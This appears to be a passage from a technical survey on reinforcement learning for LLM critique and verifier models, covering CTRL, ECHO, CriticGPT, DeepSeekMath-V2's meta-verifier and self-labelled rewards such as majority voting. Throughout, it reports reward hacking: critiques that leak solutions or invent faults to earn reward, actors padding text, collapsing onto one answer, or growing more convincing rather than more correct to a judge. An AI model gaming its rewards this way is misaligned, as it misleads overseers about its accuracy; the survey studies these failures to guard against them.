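The verdict reward seems to matter more than the order of the stages. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 48.6% with both stages and 47.6% with only the second, which still included the verdict reward. CTRL, which has no verdict reward, scored 46.1%. Small differences in these ablations may not be meaningful, though. Replacing final success with improvement in the second stage lowered the AQuA score from 56.7% to 53.9%, but the two rewards should give the same update on average, so that gap is probably due to chance.

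Later systems also reward more than the quality of the revision. *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts with images, adds a reward for scoring the actor's draft accurately and treats feedback that produces no visible improvement as neutral. *ReCrit* (2026) sets a separate reward for each of the four combinations of a right or wrong answer before and after feedback, but it trains the model that revises, not a separate critique model.

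### What the reward can't separate

A revision may pass because the critique identified the real mistake. It may also pass because the critique supplied the solution, or because the actor would have corrected itself anyway.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured self-correction directly in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model use different kinds of feedback to revise its answers on WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored out of 100.

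| Feedback | Gain over first response |
|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
| Critique of a different response | +0.55 |
| Critique from a model rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| Critique from their own method | +2.78 |

Almost half the gain from the model rewarded for better revisions was available with no critique at all. In a more extreme case from Critique-RL's tests, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 21.6% of TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, and 29.0% after critiques from the CTRL model. CTRL's verdicts were right only 21.3% of the time, about as often as if it had called every answer correct. Critique-RL's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, but the actor scored only 1.4 points higher with its critiques than with CTRL's. Most of the improvement probably came from the second attempt.

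The actor's ability to correct itself makes a critique model look more useful than it is, but it doesn't bias training. The actor's chance of fixing its answer unaided is the same whichever critique it gets, so that chance acts as another baseline.

Handing over the solution is different, because that does depend on the critique. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, but the reward doesn't enforce this. In one example, the actor has to decide whether a circle of numbers can satisfy a list of "equal" and "not equal" labels. The critique points out the flaw and then describes a complete algorithm: put equal neighbours in the same set, then check that no unequal neighbours share one. The actor only has to write the code. This is fine if the goal is a correct program, but it means the reward teaches the critique model to solve problems as well as find mistakes.

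Researchers use several safeguards against feedback that leaks the answer. *Feedback Friction* (2025) and *In-Place Feedback* (2025) mask the answer wherever it appears in the feedback. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gives a separate language model the true answer and has it check whether a hint states that answer or an equivalent value. These checks would miss the algorithm above, because it describes a method and not an answer. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) checks more broadly for feedback that leaks confidential information and makes the problem trivial. Models that had seen neither the answer nor the solution leaked less often than models that had seen either.

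A critique can also earn the reward with a wrong diagnosis. In another CTRL example, the task is to count the substrings of a binary string that have at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The actor's program counts each group correctly but adds the totals, so it counts some substrings twice. The critique mentions the overlap but also wrongly claims that the program skips some substrings. It then recommends checking every substring with nested loops. That would give the right count, so the revision would pass if it ran fast enough. On LiveCodeBench, CTRL's revisions timed out in 16.6% of cases, compared with 10.5% for first attempts.

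Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o, with access to the reference solutions, check 600 critiques that had led the actor from a wrong answer to a right one. It rated 93.3% of them as high quality and judged the verdict correct in 96.2%. In the remaining 3.8%, the critique had presumably called a wrong answer correct and the actor fixed it anyway. The audit suggests that few of the diagnoses were unsound, but it doesn't rule out leakage, since a critique containing the full solution could also be rated as high quality.

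The opposite error also occurs, because a sound critique gets no reward if the actor can't act on it. When Kim and colleagues gave the same critiques to smaller and larger actors, the larger actors followed them more closely and improved more. A judge rated critiques from larger critique models more highly, but those critiques didn't reliably help a fixed actor.

Their remedy, TAISCORE, replaces the outcome check with a language model judge, gpt-oss-120B, that reads the whole exchange. The judge assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether that aspect improved and whether the result still fits the instructions. It then gives a score from 1 to 10, which is the critique model's reward. TAISCORE produced the +2.78 in the table. After the actor trained on the revisions, TAISCORE's lead over the outcome-based reward shrank to 0.33 points (75.96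 versus 75.63). The method also relies on the judge to infer what caused an improvement from the text alone.

### Noise and the cost of revisions

Each reward is very noisy because it depends on one sampled revision. Suppose one critique gives the actor a 0.55 chance of success and another gives it 0.40. With one revision each, the better critique gets the higher reward 33% of the time, the worse one does 18% of the time, and they tie 49% of the time. Separating their average rewards by two standard errors would take almost 90 revisions per critique.

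The variance of the reward for a given problem and first response splits into two parts. If $p(c)$ is the chance of success after critique $c$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_c\big[p(c)\big] + \mathbb{E}_c\big[p(c)(1-p(c))\big].$$

The first part reflects differences between critiques, and the second reflects luck in the revision. If half the critiques have $p = 0.55$ and half have $p = 0.40$, the first part is only about 2% of the total. Training can still work because the errors average out over many problems, but it requires generating a lot of text. CTRL's settings imply 32 critiques and 32 revisions per problem in each pass through the data, or about 1.2 million revisions over two passes, plus the test runs.

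Much less extra computation is needed if the actor learns from the same revisions. In ECHO, the method from *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the actor attempts a task once, the critique model writes eight critiques of that attempt, and the actor makes a new attempt for each critique. Both models then train on the results with GRPO. Ordinary GRPO would also need a group of full attempts, so ECHO adds only the first attempt and the short critiques. Training took 11% to 25% longer, mostly because the actor had more text to process in the later attempts.

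### Training the critique model and the actor together

ECHO trains both the actor and the critique model because the actor's mistakes change as it improves. Li and colleagues tested it on four agent tasks, including online shopping and simulated science experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score was 77.9 with ECHO and 70.6 with GRPO. Late in training, new attempts without a critique gained almost nothing. On the shopping task they gained 0.2 points, compared with 7.5 for attempts with a critique, so self-correction explains little of the gain. But ECHO's critique model sees the official score and the scoring criteria, and some of its benefit may come from passing that information to the actor.

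When Li and colleagues froze the critique model, scores fell on all four tasks. The science score dropped from 82.9 to 68.6, below GRPO's 79.1. Li and colleagues attribute this to stale feedback, but the frozen model seems to have had no critique training, so the result mainly shows that training it helps. A better test of staleness would train the critique model and then freeze it partway through training.

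ECHO also changes the improvement reward so that gains near a perfect score count for more. If $s_o$ is the score of the first attempt and $s_r$ the score of the revision, both between 0 and 1, the critique model earns

$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}, \qquad \eta = 0.1.$$

Raising the score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. But all eight critiques address the same attempt, so $s_o$ cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The remaining effect is to favor critiques that sometimes lead to near-perfect scores. A critique that leads to 1.0 or 0.5 with equal probability earns more on average than one that always leads to 0.75, although a linear reward would treat them equally. Replacing this reward with the plain improvement in score lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 3.3 points on the shopping task and 4.3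 on the science task.

Kim and colleagues provide cleaner evidence for training the two models together. In one version, they trained the critique model once and then the actor. In the other, they alternated between the two models for three rounds, using the same total number of training examples. Alternating raised the actor's WritingBench score from 75.96 to 76.72. Human raters compared the two versions on 50 prompts and preferred the alternating one on 36 and the other on 5.

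### Does a critique model transfer to other actors?

Critique models can help actors they didn't train with, but usually less than the ones they did. CTRL's critiques raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round and 25.5% after five. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored 33.4% with CTRL's critiques and 35.4% with critiques from CTRL's critique model before training. Critique-RL's 7-billion-parameter model raised a 72-billion-parameter actor's score from 79.1% to 80.3% on MATH-500 and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA.

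To measure the effect of a mismatch, Kim and colleagues trained three critique models from the same starting weights, each with a different actor, and used all three to improve Qwen3-8B. The critique model trained with Qwen3-8B raised that actor's WritingBench score by 3.63 points. Those trained with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 2.75 and 2.29 points, less than the 3.08 points from a 120-billion-parameter critique model without this training.

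## How are a critique model's own judgements checked?

A critique contains a verdict on the response and reasons for it, usually a list of mistakes and their locations. Critique-RL's verdict reward doesn't depend on the reasons, and a reward based on revised answers tests them only through the actor's revision. A critique can therefore earn the verdict reward even when its reasons are wrong. Suppose the seventh step of a proof divides by a quantity that can be zero, but the critique rejects the proof for a nonexistent sign error in the third step. The verdict is still right, but an actor that follows the critique will rewrite the correct third step and leave the seventh unchanged.

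### How often the reasons are wrong

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models' judgements on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems. Experts marked the errors in each proof and separated fatal ones from those that a small correction would fix. They read every proof to the end because the first error is often not the fatal one. Each tested model judged the proofs and explained its judgements, and another language model, gpt-oss-120B, compared the explanations with the experts' notes.

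| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for reasons that match the experts' | Share of correct rejections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% |
| Average of 11 models | 57.5% | 45.2% | 21% |

About a fifth of the correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons. Some of these critiques presumably named a real error but missed the fatal one, so the share of correct rejections based on invented errors is probably below a fifth.

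A critique can identify a real fault and still reach the wrong verdict. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A full check of a critique must therefore establish both whether each fault exists and whether it justifies the verdict.

### What each check can establish

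| Check | What it verifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer label | The verdict on the whole response | The reasons, and bad reasoning that reaches a right answer |
| Step labels from people | Which step is wrong | Whether the explanation of the error is right |
| Step labels from sampled continuations | Whether a solver can still succeed after the step | Errors that the solver repairs, and correct steps that it can't build on |
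| Planted error | Whether the critique finds one known error | Whether its other complaints are real, and how well it finds natural errors |
| Second model that inspects the critique | Whether the reported faults exist | Unreported faults, and mistakes that both models share |
| Formal proof or executable test | Whether one precise claim holds | Whether that claim is the relevant one |

Even the simplest check can fail. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that the reliability of widely used answer checkers varied by 41 points, mostly because of how they handle whitespace rather than how they parse mathematics. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows that realistic bugs in checkers for maths, code and tool calls let whole families of wrong outputs pass. It recommends fuzzing a checker (testing it with many unusual inputs) before training starts.

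### Training on final verdicts alone

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a critique model using correctness labels for final answers only. Its method, Tango, alternates three updates of a 7-billion-parameter actor with one update of a critique model of the same size. The critique model judges each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then gives a final verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the answer check, plus up to 0.8 for following the format, which includes a justification for each step. Nothing checks the step judgements themselves, although the actor receives them as a small extra reward.

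Early in training, most of the actor's answers were wrong, and the critique model quickly learned to label every answer incorrect. Tango counters this by weighting each example by the inverse square root of its class's frequency. If 90% of answers are wrong, each correct one gets three times the weight of a wrong one, so correct answers carry a quarter of the total weight instead of a tenth.

The step judgements did become useful. On ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people have marked the errors, Tango's critique model scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. The actor benefited too, averaging 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO alone.

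*RL Tango* also includes a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, where a program can compute the right result of every step. Step accuracy rose together with final accuracy. But in this task one wrong letter makes the final answer wrong, so a label on the final answer is strong evidence about the steps. In mathematics, a flawed argument can still reach the right number. Tango labels that solution "correct", so a critique model that spots the flaw and rejects the solution loses its reward.

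Bad step judgements also harmed the actor's training. When the researchers froze the critique model in the toy task, the actor made no progress for 20 steps and finished worse than an actor trained with GRPO and no critique model.

### Planted errors

A critique model's judgements can be checked against a known answer if someone plants an error in the work it reviews. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used this approach at OpenAI to train CriticGPT, a critique model for code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They then rated critiques of the altered programs. The team trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used PPO to train CriticGPT against it. Raters agreed with each other more often when they could refer to a description of the bug.

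CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. But critiques that made more claims caught more bugs and also contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues turned this trade-off into a setting. Their search generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest

$$\text{reward-model score} + c \times \text{number of passages criticized},$$

where a larger $c$ favours longer critiques. They didn't know which balance would be best for training an actor. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. McAleese and colleagues also warn that inserted bugs differ from the ones that language models make naturally.

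*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the contractors with a model. Its self-play critic starts from two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct reasoning step as a wrong one. To check that the new step is harmful, another language model completes the solution several times from each version. SPC keeps the pair only if at least 75% of completions succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one. The other copy, the critique model, then judges the altered step. If it finds the error, it gets a reward of +1 and the sneaky generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed. Training also includes correct steps, so the critique model can't do well by flagging every step.

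The table shows results on single steps, half of them correct and half wrong. These ProcessBench figures aren't comparable with Tango's, which are for locating the error in a whole solution. DeltaBench contains long solutions from reasoning models.

| Training round | ProcessBench, average accuracy | DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | DeltaBench, errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 70.8% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
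| 1 | 76.8% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On DeltaBench, the critique model found fewer real errors after self-play than before it. Its average improved only because it raised fewer false alarms.

The opponents also had to be evenly matched. In one version of round 2, the sneaky generator won only 13.2% of its games, and ProcessBench accuracy fell to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues then had the generator play against the older critique model. It won 32.5% of those games, and ProcessBench accuracy reached the 77.7% shown in the table.

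SPC's reward, like Tango's, depends only on the critique's verdict. The program stores the original step, so it could also compare the critique's explanation with the actual change, but the reward doesn't use this comparison. The filter discards any mistake that the solver can recover from, so it selects severe errors.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading the proof and the critique

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, reward the reasons directly. Their critique model, which they call a verifier, reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematical experts graded a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. If the expert's grade is $s$ and the verifier's score is $s'$, the verifier earns

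$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that its output follows the required format.

Shao and colleagues point out the loophole. On a flawed proof, the verifier can earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. They therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis. It checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score, then rates the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward becomes

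$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The following table applies this formula and the meta-verifier's grading rules to several cases.

| Expert grade | Verifier's analysis | Score reward | Analysis rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scores 0, names a real fatal error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Scores 0, names only invented faults | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Scores 0, names one real and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
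| 0 | Scores 1, names no fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Scores 0.5, names the real minor error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Scores 1, names no fault | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The fourth row has a rating of 1 because the rules require the meta-verifier to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. Only the expert's grade penalizes a missed error. For a proof with a minor error, an analysis that misses the error earns 0.5, the same as one that finds it but also reports an error that isn't there.

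Adding the meta-verifier to the reward raised the average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed equally accurate. The improvement is probably real, but the same meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the measurement, so some of the gain could come from analyses that match its biases. Expert ratings of the analyses would settle whether it did.

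The actor's reward also depends on both models' judgements. The actor writes a proof followed by its own analysis of that proof, and the reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the reward for the analysis. If the proof scores zero, the actor receives 0.24 for describing its faults accurately and nothing for claiming that it is correct. Experts judged that the final system completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong outside evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the meta-verifier.

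### Labels without new expert grades

As the actor improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, the meta-verifier makes $m$ assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
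4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives step 2, the label is 1.
5. The program discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

Repeating the analysis helps when the verifier can find an error but often misses it. If each analysis has a 10% chance of catching an error, 32 independent analyses will catch it at least once 97% of the time. If the verifier can't recognize a certain kind of error at all, the proof gets a label of 1 no matter how many analyses the verifier writes, and the next verifier learns to accept that error.

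### Does rewarding the reasons improve the verdicts?

In the most direct test from 2026, Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge proofs, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward for both the verdict and the reasons. They then added further changes one at a time and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs.

| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Harmonic mean |
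|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| Plus more expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Plus repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Plus eight passes that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the reasons added 2.6 points, but the test used so few proofs that this gain could easily be chance. Balancing the training data with repaired proofs helped far more. The test also counts only verdicts, so it doesn't measure whether the reasons improved. DeepSeekMath-V2's scores didn't get more accurate when its reward began to cover the reasons, so the main argument for rewarding them is that it makes critiques trustworthy, not that it improves verdicts.

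Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, question DeepSeekMath-V2's practice of multiplying the reward for a verdict by the reward for its explanation. An explanation then gets no reward unless the verdict is right, so a model with poor verdicts gets little training on its explanations. The researchers train models to judge whether an image matches a prompt, and report better results from treating verdicts and explanations as separate tasks. Their argument is strongest when correct verdicts are rare, but guessing is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, and their starting models already scored about 0.65 on the main benchmark.

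The critique model's reasons can also be checked without a second model. The critique model draws a box around the faulty part of the image, which shows where the fault is but not what is wrong. Its reward is the area where this box overlaps a reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. This worked about as well as having a language model compare written explanations (0.661 versus 0.662 with one starting model, 0.671 versus 0.670 with another), and each reward took 0.02 milliseconds to compute instead of 20.

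*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) narrows the second model's job in a similar way. Its system rewrites a proof in a more structured form and flags possible errors there. A second pass can dismiss a flag only by quoting a passage from the original proof that supplies the missing reasoning. This catches errors that the rewriting introduced, but not mistaken mathematical objections, because the instructions forbid the second pass from judging the mathematics.

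### Formal and executable tests

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so checking the proof doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But errors can arise when the problem is translated from ordinary language into a formal statement. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 formal statements that Lean had proved and classed 73.6% as both true and non-trivial. Many still didn't express the original problem. In a small manual audit, all six arithmetic identities were faithful to the problem, but none of the six more abstract statements were. Failure to find a proof is also weak evidence that a claim is false, since the search may have missed a valid proof.

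Formal specifications of software have the same problem. *SWE-Proof* (2026) audited specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for real programming issues. Of the 1,002 that failed the audit, 95% didn't capture what was meant, and 559 had no other defect. A program could provably satisfy such a specification and still leave the issue unresolved. Ordinary unit tests don't require translating the issue into logic, but they check only the cases someone thought to include.

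### Where the chain of checkers ends

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a meta-verifier to check its verifier, but has no third model to check the meta-verifier. Instead, it relies on two sets of expert grades, one for proofs and one for analyses. Stopping there is reasonable, because confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. The quality of the reference also seems to matter more than the strength of the model that does the final check. In tests by Kong and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs when it worked alone. When it had experts' notes to compare against, its ratings of other models' critiques agreed with human ratings 96.7% of the time.

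Adding checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. If the eight passes in the last row of the table had been independent, a valid proof with an 81.4% chance of passing once would have passed all eight 19% of the time. The actual figure was 79.4%, so the passes nearly always agreed. Using eight passes caught about a third of the invalid proofs that a single pass accepted, but 15% of all invalid proofs still passed all eight times. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes another form of dependence. When a gpt-oss judge could read opening statements from both a proposer and a critic, it tended to restate their claims instead of checking them, even when its verdict was right.

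Unchecked critiques can introduce errors. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof-search system that filtered the prover's work but saved claims from critiques as reusable results. A critique might derive $p = 3/7$ from a bad assumption to show that the assumption is wrong, and the system would then store "$p = 3/7$" without the refutation.

Expert grades also go out of date, because they describe the mistakes of the models that experts examined. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some responses during training and using the results to correct the actor's updates. The same could be done for critiques. Experts would need to grade only about a hundred critiques from each version of the model to tell an average quality of 0.85 from one of 0.96.

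## What happens when the training labels come from the model itself?

In the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training, models supplied the labels for training the next verifier. Other systems go further and compute the actor's reward from the actor's own responses. Whether this works depends largely on whether any part of the label comes from outside the model, for example from a test result or a match with a known answer. A label is *anchored* if part of it does, and *unanchored* if the model's own output determines it entirely.

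### Consistency without accuracy

A bootstrapped value model's labels are anchored, because the prediction at the last token still has the observed reward as its target. Without that reward, the only remaining rule is that the value now should equal the average value one token later:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t].$$

A value model follows this rule perfectly if it predicts 0.8 for every prefix, or if it predicts the chance that the answer will be an even number. The rule only requires the predictions to be consistent forecasts of some quantity, and the final reward determines which quantity. In the earlier three-step example, where the answer was wrong, a constant prediction of 0.8 has no error at the first two steps and an error of 0.8 at the last, where the target is the observed reward.

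### A vote between two answers

Majority voting produces labels that are not anchored to known correct answers. The actor answers a problem many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and each response scores 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. A small sample may miss the actor's most likely answer, which more responses will fix. Or the most likely answer may itself be wrong, in which case more responses make a wrong label more likely. For example, if the actor gives the wrong answer A 60% of the time and the right answer B 40% of the time, A wins the vote 73% of the time with 9 responses, 95% with 65 and 99.9% with 257. In general, nobody can detect this second problem without outside information,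 because a large majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

A value model trained on these labels learns the probability that a response will end in A. It predicts 0.6 for the bare prompt, so at that point responses ending in A have an advantage of +0.4 and those ending in B have an advantage of −0.6. Making the value model more accurate doesn't help, because it just gets better at identifying the steps that lead towards B, and the actor learns to avoid them.

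*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives that, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the actor's best policy for a fixed label multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table shows what happens if each round of training doubles the odds.

| Round | Responses giving A | Responses giving B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
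| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Agreement rises towards 100% while accuracy falls from 40% to 0%. By the end, the value model predicts 1 for nearly every response, and its calibration error and Brier score, measured against the votes, are almost zero. If A had been the right answer, the same updates would have raised accuracy from 60% to 100%.

He and colleagues present a proof that agreement converges to 1 if the answer that leads at the start keeps leading and its share rises at every step. Strictly, a rising share could still level off below 1. The convergence rate they give applies to updates that reach the best policy, but real updates go only partway. If training on one problem had no effect on the others, final accuracy would equal the share of problems where the right answer led at the start.

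### Large gains on the test questions

Voting has nevertheless produced large improvements. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains an actor on a benchmark's questions without their answers. The actor writes 64 responses per question for the vote, and GRPO trains on 32 of them. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
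|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much when trained on votes as when trained on the true answers. Replacing GRPO with PPO made little difference in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

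Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish and present an answer. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% on problems of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems rose to 71.2%.

Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the voted labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

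That 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because training can move the actor towards a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct. Suppose 10% of the responses give the right answer, 17% give the same wrong answer, and the other 73% give wrong answers that are all different. The popular wrong answer becomes the label, so the 73% correctly receive a reward of 0. Subtracting the group mean then gives the popular wrong answer an advantage of +0.83 and every other response, including the right ones, an advantage of −0.17.

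The calculation leaves out the effect that training on one problem has on the answers to others. This effect probably explains how a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on AMC rose to more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes. He and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Each time, the actor's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The result is weaker than it looks because training directly on those two problems had also corrected the actor's answers to them, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

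### When accuracy collapses

The gains can reverse with longer training on larger datasets. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels chosen by a vote among 32 responses and compared the results with training on true answers. The two methods reached similar peak accuracy on held-out tests when the training problems came from MATH or past AIME competitions. When they trained on DAPO-17k, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose at a similar rate at first. Accuracy with voted labels then peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of the final level with true answers, and fell, while accuracy with true answers kept improving. The MATH run with voted labels also collapsed when it continued beyond two passes through the data.

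When the collapse happened, the reward for agreement and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped suddenly. Afterwards, the actor wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree. This failure is worse than the one in the 60/40 example, where the actor at least settles on an answer it was already likely to give for that problem.

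He and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by tuning the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Even their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through DAPO-17k. The timing also depended on the starting model. Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those from true answers, fell to nearly zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Reward accuracy stayed above 80% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

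The time to collapse has been proposed as a way to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains, and the test required generating 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. Measuring collapse requires true answers, because it is defined as reward accuracy falling below 1%, although the test is described as not needing them.

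The small dataset helps explain why TTRL was stable. When He and colleagues trained on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps, accuracy remained stable. With 512 or more, the voting reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. On a set as small as AIME 2024, the votes soon become unanimous, so all the advantages are zero and training effectively stops. In one run, the initial votes were wrong on nearly all of 32 problems, and the actor became consistently wrong on them, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. Training on a small set can therefore avoid damaging the actor's general ability without correcting its answers to the problems in that set.

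### Confidence as a reward

The actor's token probabilities can also provide a reward without voting. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) puts several rewards that depend only on these probabilities into one general form, which measures confidence at each token, averages it over the response and rescales the result. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such rewards are useful only where confidence is statistically related to correctness.

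He et al. compared four of them with majority voting. Here $p_t$ is the actor's distribution over the next token, $y_t$ is the token it chose, $T$ is the length of the response, $H$ is entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and $U$ is the uniform distribution.

| Reward | Formula | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer wins the vote, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ | Slow decline |
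| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Repetitive text |
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |

The formulas explain the last three failures. Multiplying probabilities penalizes length, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens give 0.00003. Averaging removes that penalty but rewards padding. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 tokens of perfectly predictable repetition halves the average to 0.25 without improving the solution.

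### Actors that judge their own answers

If the actor's own written verdict is the only reward, the label is still not tied to correctness, even though a written verdict seems more demanding than a vote because the model has to examine the answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this by training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on school maths problems. After one round, the judge's pass rate had risen from 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, while the share of correct answers stayed between 23% and 25%. In two of those three runs, a different model, Qwen3-4B, also judged the responses. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from about 35% to more than 60%, so the actor hadn't merely exploited a quirk of its own judgement.

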